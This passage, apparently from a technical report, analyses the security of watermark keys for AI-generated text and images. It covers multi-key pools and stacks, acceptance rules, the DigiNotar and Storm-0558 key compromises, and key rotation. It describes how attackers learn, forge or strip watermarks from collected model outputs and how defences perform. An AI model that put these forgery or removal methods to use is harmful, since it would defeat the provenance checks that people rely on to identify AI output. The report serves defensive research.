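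They measured this with a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as well. Unmarked text has a median p-value of 0.5, and a smaller value means a clearer mark. The median for the trained model's 200-token texts rose sharply with the length of the context:

| Green list depends on | Median p-value, original watermarked model | Median p-value, trained model |
|---|---|---|
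| Nothing (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One preceding token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two preceding tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The trained model reproduced the fixed list almost as well as the original, but making the list depend on the two preceding tokens hid most of the pattern. Weakening the watermark also helped to hide the pattern. When Gu's group halved the bias δ for a list that depends on one preceding token, the trained model's median p-value rose to 0.02. The original model's rose too, to 10⁻⁵, so the provider would have found its own texts harder to recognise.

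The second model learned the watermark better with more training. In a variant where it could learn from the first model's full probabilities, which customers don't normally see, five times as much training lowered the median for two preceding tokens from 0.1 to 0.012. Gu and colleagues saw no sign that learning was levelling off, and concluded that such watermarks take longer to learn but remain learnable.

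An appendix reports a test with two keys. One key marked half the training samples and the other marked the rest, in random order, which resembled a key pool of two. The original models used either a green list or one of two forms of keyed sampling as their watermark.

| Watermark | One key for all samples | Two keys: first key | Two keys: second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one preceding token | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 0.03 |
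| Keyed sampling, two preceding tokens | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Keyed sampling from a fixed secret sequence | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

The trained models picked up both signals, but generally much more weakly than with one key. Gu and colleagues describe the two keys' results as similar, which is true of the first two watermarks but not the third. For the third, the second key's p-value was 0.0001, the lowest the test could give, while the first key's signal was faint. With the green list, a typical text would not have reached a detection threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003.

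The experiment doesn't establish how much of the weakening came from mixing the keys. Each key marked only 320,000 samples, half as many as the single key did, and training on less data also weakened the signal with just one key. Gu and colleagues suggested that using several keys might protect a provider against forgery, and Aremu's group later developed such a defence.

Carmona and colleagues repeated the training method in 2026 with 10,000 marked texts and a detector that accepts or rejects each forgery. They again found that short contexts were easy to learn and long ones were hard. With Mistral-7B, the detector accepted 100 per cent of the trained model's texts for the fixed list, 83 per cent for a list that depends on one preceding token, and 9 per cent for SynthID-Text. They used only single keys, so their study supports the 2023 finding about context length but does not test the one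 about two keys.

None of these experiments involved a watermark stack. But because every text in a stack carries every key's pattern, collecting outputs, unlike stealing one key, can probably expose all the layers at once. A forger may not need to separate the patterns, since they can imitate the combined preference for certain tokens without working out which key caused it. In a pool, each text is evidence about only one key, so an observer needs more texts to learn all the keys' patterns equally well.

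Some layers of a stack may be more exposed than others. Cocktail, the watermark by Feng's group, has a robust mark that depends on one preceding token and a fragile mark that depends on all the preceding text. If repetition matters as much as Carmona's results suggest, observers would learn the robust mark far sooner and might never learn the fragile one. This is also an inference, because Feng's group didn't test whether an observer could learn either mark. It suggests that adding a long-context layer could protect a stack against forgery in a way that another short-context layer would not, if the acceptance rule requires the long-context mark. Edited texts would then often fail the test.

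### What access to a detector changes

Someone who has estimated a pattern from outputs alone needs access to a detector to check whether the estimate is good enough. The forgers in Carmona's study had no such access, so the low acceptance rates for long contexts may not apply where the public can use a detector.

In their paper on Google's image watermark, Gowal and colleagues describe how an attacker's chances depend on what they have access to. Some can only submit images and see the result, while others have the detector's complete code and parameters. An attacker may also have secret keys, or pairs of images that are identical except for the watermark. Such pairs make it much easier to attack systems like Google's, which add the watermark to a finished image. A watermark added during generation doesn't produce such pairs, because there is no unmarked original.

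Gowal's group considers three ways to run the system:

- Google can keep both the marking tool and the detector internal, or let outsiders use only the detector. The pairs then stay inside the company, and Google controls who can submit queries and who has the keys.
- Google can offer both tools to other companies as a service. Those companies can then produce pairs, and may hold secrets of their own.
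- Google can publish one or both tools as open models. Anyone can then study them, which may also help an opponent attack the related models that Google keeps private.

Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries per second to a detector that outsiders can use. They focus on attacks that use only queries, rather than on a determined opponent who has the complete model, but they test the watermark against stronger attacks than they expect.

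They also explored a protection that doesn't depend on the watermark staying secret. Google could store a compact fingerprint of each image it generates, and accept an image as its own only if the image has the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint. A forger who had learned the pattern perfectly would still fail if Google had never generated a similar picture. But fingerprints take up storage, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would eventually need to delete older entries.

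Google opened its detector website for images, video and audio to everyone in early October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, dates the opening to October 6, while Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports it as October 7 news. Until then, only selected testers could use the website, although people could already check files in the Gemini app. According to Rijo, users must sign in and stay within daily limits, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks. The site also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

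These rules slow repeated testing, but a ban in the terms of use doesn't physically prevent it. For an image, the website reports only whether it found a watermark, which gives an opponent less information than a numerical score would. For video and audio, it also identifies the marked segments. Businesses can also test content through a detection service that Google has launched on its cloud platform.

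Access to text detectors is narrower. Google DeepMind's public detector doesn't cover text, and Anthropic's is still in private preview. Applicants fill in a request form, so Anthropic can decide who tests texts against its key. It plans to expand access over time, and some of the new users may want to test a forgery.

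## Tests of whether one watermark key reveals another

Researchers who design watermarks with several keys usually check that the keys don't interfere with one another. They mark content with key B, run the detector with key A, and confirm that it finds nothing. A scheme that passes this test has detector separation. A provider worried about leaks also needs secrecy after a leak, which means that having key A doesn't help anyone find or imitate key B.

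Secrecy after a leak requires detector separation. If the detector with key A reacted to content marked with key B, anyone who held key A could predict part of key B's pattern and exploit it. But detector separation doesn't guarantee secrecy. TimeMark's detector reliably tells neighbouring keys apart, yet anyone who has one of those keys can compute the next.

Che, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *MoSign*, tested 64 keys against one another for a watermark in the body movements of virtual-reality users. With a wrong key, the detector matched an average of 31.51 of 63 bits, compared with 31.5 expected by chance, and wrongly accepted 84 of 516,096 short stretches of movement. This is strong evidence that a detector using one key rarely accepts a watermark made with another, but the cross-check did not test whether someone could use one key to find another.

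To test secrecy, researchers would give an opponent key A and measure whether this makes key B easier to find or imitate, much as in the formal game for derived keys. They seldom run such a test on watermarks, perhaps partly because of the field's definitions. Cao and colleagues' survey of image watermarks defines the key as something that "will never be exposed", which leaves out what happens after a leak.

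Keys that a provider generated independently can still be compromised together if they rely on a shared component, such as a neural network that turns every key into a pattern, the generator that produces all the marked content, or a secret seed from which a hash function computes the keys. If the shared component mixes the keys, the detectors are no longer separate. If the component is secret, an attacker who obtains it can weaken or expose every key at once.

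### Four keys trained into one language model

A company that publishes a model's weights can't make users run a watermarking step, because users control the software. It can instead train the model itself to favour green tokens. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) use this training in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* to help a company recognise its model when someone else offers it as a service without permission.

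In an experiment described in an appendix, the researchers trained up to four keys into the small open model Llama-3.2-1B. Each key had its own trigger, a special token at the start of the text, and the model learned to imitate that key's green lists whenever the trigger was present. For each key, the model then wrote 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and they ran every key's detector on them.

When the model had learned only one key, the detector recognised more than 95 per cent of the marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With four keys, the average detection rate fell to about 50 per cent. Some detectors also gave unusually many positive results on passages marked with a different key. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the model distinguishes the keys imperfectly and slightly mixes their effects.

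The keys were separate, so on this account the mixing came from one set of weights learning all four patterns. Chance may also have contributed. The green lists depended on only one preceding token, so a few very common tokens determined much of each text's score. If two keys happened to favour similar words after "the" or "of", each key's detector would react to the other key's texts even if the model had learned both keys perfectly. Running the same four keys in an ordinary watermarking generator would show how much of the effect comes from training.

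Two watermarks interfered less when only one was trained into the weights. In the main experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues trained one key into each of three models, added an ordinary green-list watermark during generation, and still detected the trained key in every trial. This task was easier, though, because the detector combined up to 1,000 responses for each decision, while in the four-key experiment it judged each passage separately.

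### CHORD's keys as reorderings

Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *CHORD* that a deployed system must support several keys "so that compromising one key does not expose others". CHORD is a watermark for image generators that work like language models. The generators in the main experiments build a picture from a grid of 256 tokens, choosing each one from a codebook of 16,384.

A green list can mark these tokens, but editing disrupts detection more than it does in text. The detector has to convert the picture back into tokens, and even a slight edit changes many of them. Rotating a picture by 5 degrees changed 96 per cent of its tokens, and strong JPEG compression changed 61 per cent. If the list depends on the exact preceding tokens, the detector then can't recover it at most positions. A fixed list avoids this problem, but observers can learn it easily.

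CHORD replaces the hash function with a small neural network. The network's main input is an average of the preceding block of 32 tokens, in which visually similar tokens count as nearly the same. It also takes the last token and the position in the grid, and it computes a number between −1 and +1 for every token in the codebook. The generator multiplies these numbers by a constant and adds them to its raw scores, and the detector averages the numbers for the tokens it finds. Most edits replace a token with a similar one, so the block's average barely changes and the network returns almost the same numbers.

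All keys use the same network. Each key is a secret reordering of the network's output, and the first, called the base key, leaves the order unchanged. For example, with a codebook of four tokens, the network might return 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8, and a second key might take these numbers in the order 3, 1, 4, 2.

| Token | Number under the base key | Number under the second key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
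| 2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The base key favours tokens 1 and 3, and the second key favours tokens 1 and 2. With 16,384 tokens, two random reorderings produce almost unrelated patterns. The network returns new numbers at each position, but a key always reorders them the same way. A provider can therefore add a key without spending about four hours retraining the network.

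Fu and colleagues tested detector separation with four keys and 240 images per key. They set every detector's threshold so that about 1 per cent of 240 unmarked images would pass. The table shows the share of images each detector accepted.

| Images marked with | Base key's detector | Key 2's detector | Key 3's detector | Key 4's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base key | 100% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
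| Key 2 | 1.7% | 100% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Key 3 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Key 4 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 100% |
| No key | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Images marked with a different key passed 2.5 per cent of the time on average, about twice as often as unmarked ones. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of images used to set each threshold. That is plausible, because the unmarked images in the last row were also used to set the thresholds and so must pass at close to the intended rate. The average scores also support this explanation, since the score with a wrong key was −0.314, close to the −0.319 for unmarked images, while the score with the right key was +0.392.

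In a further test, Fu and colleagues halved the watermark's strength, to its normal setting. An image marked with the wrong key then scored higher than an unmarked one in about 53 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no relation. The detector therefore separates the keys well, with at most a slight remaining link between them.

### What a leaked CHORD key would expose

Most of the secrecy tests assume an opponent who knows how CHORD works but has neither a key nor the network. After studying 500 marked images, such an opponent could tell favoured tokens from the rest with 53.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only 2.0 per cent of 300 attempted forgeries passed the detector. The same approach succeeded in 96.3 per cent of attempts against ClusterMark, a watermark whose lists depend on which of 64 groups the preceding token belongs to.

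Larger collections of images helped the opponent a little. In the series of tests least favourable to CHORD, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent with 100 images to 58.1 per cent with 2,000. Fu and colleagues regard this as close to chance, but a large provider's customers could collect many more than 2,000 images.

In a separate test, closer to the situation after a leak, Fu and colleagues assumed that the network had become public and only the reordering was still secret. From 500 marked images, the opponent recovered about 38 to 46 of the reordering's 16,384 entries (0.23 to 0.28 per cent), depending on the key. Blind guessing would get about one right.

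The percentage counts only entries that the opponent recovered exactly, but a forger may not need exact entries. Fu and colleagues trained the network to give similar tokens similar numbers, so a slightly wrong entry may be nearly as useful as the right one. They don't report whether this opponent could forge an image, or how much more it would learn from more images. A key uses the same reordering at every position in every image, so all 128,000 tokens in the 500 images are evidence about that reordering.

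Fu and colleagues did not give the opponent a key in any of their multi-key tests. In their design, each reordering comes from its own seed, which is a reason to expect that one reveals nothing about another. A reordering is also of little use by itself, because it rearranges numbers that only the network can produce.

But someone who steals a key by copying a working generator or detector also gets the network, since both need it to run. The thief can then imitate the stolen key's mark, and only the secrecy of the other reorderings protects the remaining keys. The known-network test examined this protection. The base key would lose almost all of its protection because it has no reordering. It affects the network's input directly only for the first 32 of the 256 tokens, and after that its pattern depends on the network alone. A provider could avoid this weakness by using only keys that have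 a reordering.

The number of ways to arrange 16,384 tokens has nearly 62,000 digits, but Fu and colleagues generate each reordering from a 64-bit seed, which can produce only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them. The protection also depends on drawing the seeds at random. The experiments used 2024, 1337, 42 and 7, which is fine for a test, but if a provider chose such numbers, anyone who had the network could easily guess its other keys.

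### WIND's theorem about the remaining keys

Arabi, Feuer and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about secrecy after a leak in *Hidden in the Noise*. Their watermark, WIND, marks an image through the starting noise of a diffusion model. For each image, the provider picks a noise at random from a large set (100,000 in the main experiments). To check an image, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the noise and looks for a match in the set. Each noise in the set works like a key.

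The provider computes the noises as it needs them. For noise number i, it calculates

seed = hash(i, s)

where s is a secret random string called the salt, and feeds the seed into a pseudorandom generator that produces the noise.

According to the theorem, an opponent who has learned one noise, its number and even its seed still can't recover the salt or produce the correct noise for any other number. Arabi and colleagues assume that nobody has broken the hash function and that the salt is long, random and kept private.

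This is the standard way to derive many keys from a master key, with the salt as the master key and the number as the label. The hash function's outputs must look random to anyone who lacks the salt. This is a stronger requirement than irreversibility, since an irreversible function can still give related outputs for the numbers 7 and 8. Widely used hash functions appear to meet the stronger requirement when the salt is long enough.

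The salt is also common to all the keys, so anyone who obtains it can compute all 100,000 noises. The provider has to give it to the detector, which recomputes the noises during its search.

The theorem covers what one noise reveals about another, but not what the images reveal about their own noises. Arabi and colleagues tested that experimentally, measuring the similarity between two noises on a scale where unrelated noises score about 0 and identical ones score 1. They considered a detection threshold of 0.5. When the provider reversed the generation process with its own model, the estimated noise had an average similarity of 0.888 to the true one. An imitator limited to a different, public model produced images that scored only 0.166 on average.

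WIND's resistance to forgery therefore depends on keeping both the image model and the salt private. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this only against some attacks, and that an opponent might learn something about a noise without full access to the model. Someone who stole the model could estimate the noise behind each WIND image they found without learning the salt, even though the noises are independent of one another. Arabi and colleagues consider this a lesser concern, since a thief who has the model could make any watermark for it rather useless.

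WIND has a second mark, which speeds up the search. The provider divides the noises into groups and adds a pattern to each noise to identify its group. With 2,048 groups, about 49 noises share each pattern, so the pattern recurs far more often than any single noise. When Arabi and colleagues tried a published attack that learns from collected images, it could forge or remove the group pattern but not the noise mark underneath.

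The detector could still find the noise mark, but only by searching all 100,000 noises. The quick version of the detector searches a single group, so it fails if it misreads the group pattern. Heavy cropping caused this failure in most images, and the quick version recognised only 6 per cent of them, while the full search recognised 93 per cent. The quick detector therefore needs both marks, even though neither mark reveals the other.

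The theorem also doesn't cover what someone can do with the one noise they have. WIND's detector accepts an image that matches any noise in the set, so an image that convincingly imitated one noise would pass even if the other 99,999 were secret. Arabi and colleagues suggest that the provider could link each noise to more information about the image, or record the prompts used with that noise, and check a suspicious image against this data.

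## How many keys the detector demands

WIND's detector requires only one match. A provider could instead require several, or reject content that matches too many keys. Even if the keys are independent, what a thief can do with one of them depends on which rule the provider chooses.

### Four acceptance rules

Suppose a provider has four keys and a thief obtains one. Under an any-key rule, the detector accepts a text if it finds at least one key's mark. Under an all-keys rule, it accepts only if it finds all four. Under an exactly-one rule, it accepts a text with one mark but rejects a text with two or more. Under a combined-score rule, it adds up the scores for all the keys and compares the total with a single threshold.

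An all-keys rule makes sense only for a watermark stack, where each text carries every mark, and an exactly-one rule only for a key pool, where each genuine text carries a single mark.

| Acceptance rule | Forgery with the leaked key | Removal with the leaked key |
|---|---|---|
| Any key, stack | The leaked key is enough | The other three marks still identify the text |
| Any key, pool | The leaked key is enough | Easier for the quarter of texts that carry the leaked key |
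| All keys, stack | The forger still has to imitate three other marks | Easier for every text, because losing one mark is enough |
| Exactly one key, pool | The leaked key is enough | Easier for the quarter of texts that carry the leaked key |
| Combined score, stack | A strong mark under the leaked key may be enough | The other marks still count towards the total |

The all-keys rule works like a set of signatures that must all verify. It protects best against forgery after a leak, but it makes genuine marks easier to lose. If four marks each had an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving an edit, all four would survive 66 per cent of the time and at least one would survive 99.99 per cent of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because marks in the same words tend to weaken together. A provider can also choose a rule in between. Kahng and Liu, for example, require two marks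 out of three for computer chips.

An all-keys rule also needs a strict threshold for each key. Suppose the provider tolerates an overall false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If the four tests are independent, each could pass about 32 per cent of unmarked texts, because 0.32 to the fourth power is about 0.01. But a thief with one key would then pass the other three tests by luck about 3 per cent of the time, and a thief with three keys would pass the last one about 32 per cent of the time.

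Combined scores have a similar weakness. If the detector adds four independent z-scores and divides by √4 to keep the usual scale, a genuine text that scores 4 under every key has a combined score of 8. A text that scores 12 under the leaked key and zero under the others has a combined score of 6, which still passes a threshold of 4. The provider can prevent this by also requiring a minimum score for each key.

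### DigiNotar and the any-key rule

Web browsers use an any-key rule. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority digitally signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to that site. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, browsers at the time trusted about 600 authorities and accepted a certificate for any website from any of them. The whole system was therefore only as secure as the weakest authority.

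In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation report for the Dutch government, found that the intruder entered the outer network on June 17, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1 and produced the first false certificate on July 10. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. No other authority had to fail for someone to spend weeks using one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

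DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, and the intruder could misuse them there without taking them out. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and an inactive key couldn't sign anything. The card for one group of authorities, which served electronic payments in shops, was reportedly in a vault throughout the break-in.

The intruder controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's authorities and held the logs, which someone had altered. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could still rely on certificates from the affected authorities, because a false one might pass the same browser checks as a genuine one. Browser makers therefore had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also invalidated its genuine certificates, and the company went bankrupt. ENISA noted that this remedy would have been far more disruptive for Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market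 and had suffered a similar attack that March.

Under an any-key rule, adding keys makes a useful leak more likely. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four keys will leak that year is 3.9 per cent. ENISA discussed, as one improvement, letting a website specify which authority it uses, so that browsers would reject certificates from the rest.

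### A Microsoft key accepted outside its scope

A provider can restrict each key to one kind of content, but this helps only if the detector enforces the restriction. Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business email, which its servers used to sign tokens, digital passes that show a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 obtained a consumer key from 2016 and signed tokens with it. The group, which the Board linked to the Chinese government, used the tokens to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

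The consumer key should not have worked for business accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the information needed to check both kinds of key in a single place, and each application had to verify that a key matched the type of account. Microsoft's software library checked that a signature was mathematically valid, but not that the key matched the account type. The mail system's developers assumed the library checked both, so from 2022 the mail system accepted either key for business email.

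One stolen consumer key, combined with this error, gave the group access to essentially any Microsoft Exchange Online account. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had at first suggested that the key leaked in a crash report, but later said it had found no crash report containing it.

A watermark provider could make the same mistake. If it uses separate keys for text and images, or for each product, its detector has to check that the key it finds is the right one for the content it is examining.

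### One random key per response

Aremu and colleagues designed their acceptance rule against forgers who learn a watermark from collected texts. The rule works with existing watermarks:

1. The provider creates a pool of r secret keys.
2. For each request, it picks one key at random and marks the response with that key only.
3. To check a text, the detector tests it under every key, with a threshold that allows for the number of tests.
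4. If the detector finds no key, it treats the text as not the provider's. If it finds exactly one, it accepts the text as genuine. If it finds two or more, it rejects the text.

A forger who collects responses watermarked with four different keys, but can't tell which key marked which response, learns a blend of the four patterns. Text that imitates the blend tends to set off several detectors at once, so it would pass a rule that accepts any matching key but fail one that requires exactly one match.

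The threshold in step 3 has to be higher than for a single key. If four independent tests each flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts, at least one of them would flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. Aremu and colleagues keep the overall rate at 1 per cent with the Šidák correction, a standard statistical formula. The rate for each key is

α = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 0.00251

so each test may flag only about 0.25 per cent of unmarked texts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from z = 2.33 for one key to z = 2.81 for four. Consider an 800-token text and a green list that holds a quarter of the vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about 200 green tokens. With one key the detector would require 229, and with four it would require 235. With eight keys the threshold would be about z = 3.02.

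The formula assumes that the tests are independent on unmarked text. The Bonferroni correction doesn't need this assumption and divides the allowed error by the number of keys. For four keys, this gives 0.25 per cent each, almost the same result. *Where is the Watermark?* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) suggests this correction for an image watermark that picks a random key for each block of a picture. A genuinely watermarked picture would then usually carry several keys, so an exactly-one rule would reject it. The paper's experiments use only one key.

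The stricter rule reduced accuracy only slightly. Aremu and colleagues found that their detector missed none of the provider's own texts with one or two keys, 2 per cent with three and 3 per cent with four. In theory, a text marked with one of four keys also tests positive for another by chance about 0.75 per cent of the time.

A user who combines passages from several genuine responses can also produce a text in which the detector finds two or more keys. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that a provider flag such a text for review rather than automatically accuse anyone of forgery. Finding several keys may still alert the provider to an organised campaign, whereas a failed forgery in a single-key scheme looks like ordinary unmarked text.

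### A bound on forgery, and its assumptions

Suppose a forged text has the same probability p of setting off each of the r detectors, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that it sets off only the first is p(1 − p)^(r−1), because the other r − 1 must all stay silent. Any of the r detectors could be the one that reacts, so the probability that exactly one does is

P = rp(1 − p)^(r−1)

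This is zero if p is 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to p is

r(1 − p)^(r−2) · (1 − rp)

which is zero between those two values only when p = 1/r. Substituting that value gives the highest possible success rate for the forger:

P ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

| Keys in the pool | Calculation | Highest chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 4 | (3/4)³ | 42.2% |
| 8 | (7/8)⁷ | 39.3% |

The bound approaches 1/e, or about 36.8 per cent, as the number of keys grows, so adding keys beyond the first few lowers it only slightly. A forger who imitates the blend more accurately may succeed far less often than the bound allows. With four keys, a forged text passes 42.2 per cent of the time if p is 0.25, 25 per cent if p is 0.5, and 0.4 per cent if p is 0.9.

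The bound holds however many texts the forger has collected, which is its main attraction. But it requires all of the following:

- The forger can't reliably sort the collected texts by key.
- A forged text is equally likely to set off each detector.
- Whether one detector reacts is independent of whether the others do.

The revised paper by Aremu and colleagues stresses that a provider can't guarantee these conditions just by hiding which key marked each text. Independence matters as much as equal probabilities. If a forger's texts always set off exactly one of four per-key detectors, each equally often, every per-key detector reacts with probability 0.25, as in the worst case above, but the overall detector accepts every forgery because the outcomes are not independent.

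*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, October 2026) restates these conditions. It describes a system that chooses watermark settings for each request according to rules the provider writes in ordinary language, with the key pool as an optional addition. It emphasises that the bound applies to a single attempt and is "not negligible", unlike the guarantees of cryptographic signatures. If each attempt had a 42.2 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. In the same worst case, however, at least one of the five would set off several keys about 78 per cent of the time, which might alert the provider.

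*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* adds no evidence that the conditions hold in practice. All its experiments use one fixed pair of keys for generation and detection, and they test neither the key pool nor forgery.

### How the rule performed

Aremu and colleagues compared the exactly-one rule with an any-key rule, using the same kind of pool and changing nothing else. The simulated forgers trained on marked texts, and an attempt counted as successful only if the text it produced was both harmful and accepted by the detector. The table gives the results for a provider that uses Llama-13B with SelfHash, whose green list depends on several tokens, including the one under consideration. The prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

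| Keys in the pool | Any-key rule | Exactly-one rule | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | None |
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 35% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% | 42.2% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% | 40.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% | 39.3% |

Extra keys reduced forgery even under the any-key rule, probably because each pattern was fainter in the mixture and the threshold was higher. The exactly-one rule reduced it much further. The difference was largest for Unigram, which uses one fixed green list per key. In tests with six other provider models and four keys, forgers succeeded in 60 to 68 per cent of attempts against the any-key rule and 5 to 16 per cent against the exactly-one rule.

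The exactly-one rule also worked against forgers who used the training method that Gu's group had studied. On the AdvBench prompts, these forgers succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts against a single key. With four keys, they succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts under the any-key rule and 6 per cent under the exactly-one rule. On a second set of harmful questions, the exactly-one rule reduced their success rate to 1 per cent.

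Some of the results with two keys exceed the theoretical bound of 50 per cent. When the provider used Mistral-7B, forgers succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts against SelfHash and 56 per cent against Unigram. Chance may explain part of the excess, because each set had only 100 prompts, which the researchers ran with five random seeds. The excess may also mean that the detectors' outcomes were not fully independent.

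Mixing different types of watermark also helped. When the provider chose at random among four green-list variants, each with its own key, forgers succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on AdvBench and 13 per cent on the second set. With four keys of a single type, the rates were 15 to 26 per cent on AdvBench and 16 to 23 per cent on the second set. However, the bound does not necessarily apply to a mixed pool. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* points out that a forged text may be more likely to set off one type of watermark than another, so a mixed pool would need its own proof.

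A smaller test used Tree-Ring, a watermark for diffusion models. Using four keys cut the forger's success rate from 100 to 2 per cent when the forger had at least 200 marked images. With only five images, the forger still succeeded 45 per cent of the time, though the forgeries were poor in quality. Aremu and colleagues suggest that a small collection may by chance come mostly from one key.

### When a forger can isolate one key

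The defence loses most of its value if forgers can sort the marked texts by key. Aremu and colleagues tested this with four SelfHash keys and gave some forgers texts labelled with the key that had marked each one. After studying 5,000 examples per key, these forgers could sort new texts with 92 per cent accuracy, and 65 per cent of their forgeries succeeded. That is well above the theoretical bound of 42.2 per cent and close to the 75 per cent success rate against a single key. The researchers think sorting errors kept the rate from rising further.

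Other forgers received no labels and tried to group the texts by key themselves. They succeeded up to 62 per cent of the time against Unigram, the weaker watermark, and up to 45 per cent against SelfHash. Those who also didn't know how the watermark was configured still reached 62 per cent against Unigram, but almost never succeeded against SelfHash with 5,000 texts per key.

A thief who steals a key doesn't need to sort anything. If they use it to write a text with a strong mark, the detector finds that key, and each of the other three reacts by chance only about 0.25 per cent of the time. The text therefore passes about 99 per cent of the time, and would still do so with eight keys in the pool. The bound assumes that all the detectors are equally likely to react, so it doesn't apply here. One reacts almost every time and the others almost never do, as with a genuine response.

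Aremu and colleagues assume that the provider stores its keys securely. They write that replacing keys (rotation) or other safeguards "may still be necessary if keys are compromised". They also say that any keyed watermark becomes vulnerable if outsiders can reliably infer which key marked a text.

The rule also accepts a genuine response that someone has slightly altered, since its single key usually remains detectable. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make small changes to watermarked texts so that they became false or meant the opposite. The detector still identified about 94 per cent as watermarked. Stronger watermarks made the problem worse because they survived more changes.

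### More keys can make removal easier

Pang and colleagues had already found that using more keys has a disadvantage. They tested an ordinary green-list watermark on Llama-2-7B, with thresholds that kept the false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Forgers learned the watermark from 2.2 million tokens of output. Other attackers tried to use the model to obtain text that the detector would not recognise.

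| Number of keys | Successful forgeries | Successful removals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 36.2% |
| More than 7 | Close to 0% | More than 97% |

With one key, 91 per cent of forgeries succeeded. Using three keys prevented most of these, but more than a third of removal attempts then succeeded.

Each key pushes the model's choices in a different direction. A single key biases every response the same way, but the biases of many keys largely average out, so someone who sees enough of the model's choices under different keys can work out what it would tend to choose without a watermark. A stack should be less exposed to this kind of averaging because it applies the same keys to every response.

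Aremu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about removal, reporting that extra keys had almost no effect, but they tested a different attack. Their attackers paraphrased finished responses that each carried one key, while attackers in the experiments by Pang's group could compare the model's output under several keys. With an ordinary paraphrasing tool, 1 to 3 per cent of SelfHash texts escaped detection, and with a stronger one, 88 to 90 per cent did. The rates were about the same for pools of one to four keys.

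The detector in Pang and colleagues' study reports the highest score across keys, so a match on any one key is enough, while the detector from Aremu's group requires exactly one key to match. This difference matters for forgery but probably not for removal, since Pang and colleagues note that their removal method doesn't depend on how the detector combines scores. A scheme that draws a new key from a pool for each response also lets users see output under many keys, so it is probably vulnerable to the same removal method. Aremu's group did not test this.

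The forgery figures are also hard to compare. With three keys and an any-key rule, forgers succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts in Pang's study and in 56 to 61 per cent in the main AdvBench tests by Aremu's group, which attacked SelfHash. Aremu's group allowed a false-positive rate ten times as high, used a stronger watermark and worked with responses up to four times as long. All three differences probably made it easier for an imperfect forgery to pass.

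Pang and colleagues considered three keys the best compromise in their tests, but they thought attacks still succeeded too often to ignore. They recommend defence in depth, with limits on how fast each user can query the model, identity checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Query limits make both forgery and removal harder, because both depend on collecting output, but they don't protect against a thief who already has a key.

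## Replacing a leaked watermark key

A provider that loses a key has to notice the loss, switch to a new key, and decide how its detector should treat everything it has already published. Switching keys is fairly simple for a provider that runs its own model, since it only has to change a setting wherever the generator runs. But a provider that has trained a mark into published weights can't replace the mark in copies that other people have downloaded.

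Noticing the loss can be harder, especially if someone has estimated the key's pattern from ordinary outputs. The provider's first evidence may be a forged text, but the detector accepts that text, so the provider needs some other reason to doubt it.

How much a new key helps also depends on how the old one leaked. If someone stole the old key, a new random key is secret as long as the thief can't reach the place where the provider stores it. If someone estimated the old key from watermarked text, they can immediately start collecting text marked with the new one. A provider worried about estimation therefore has to change keys regularly, before anyone can collect enough text to estimate the current key.

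### Texts already in circulation

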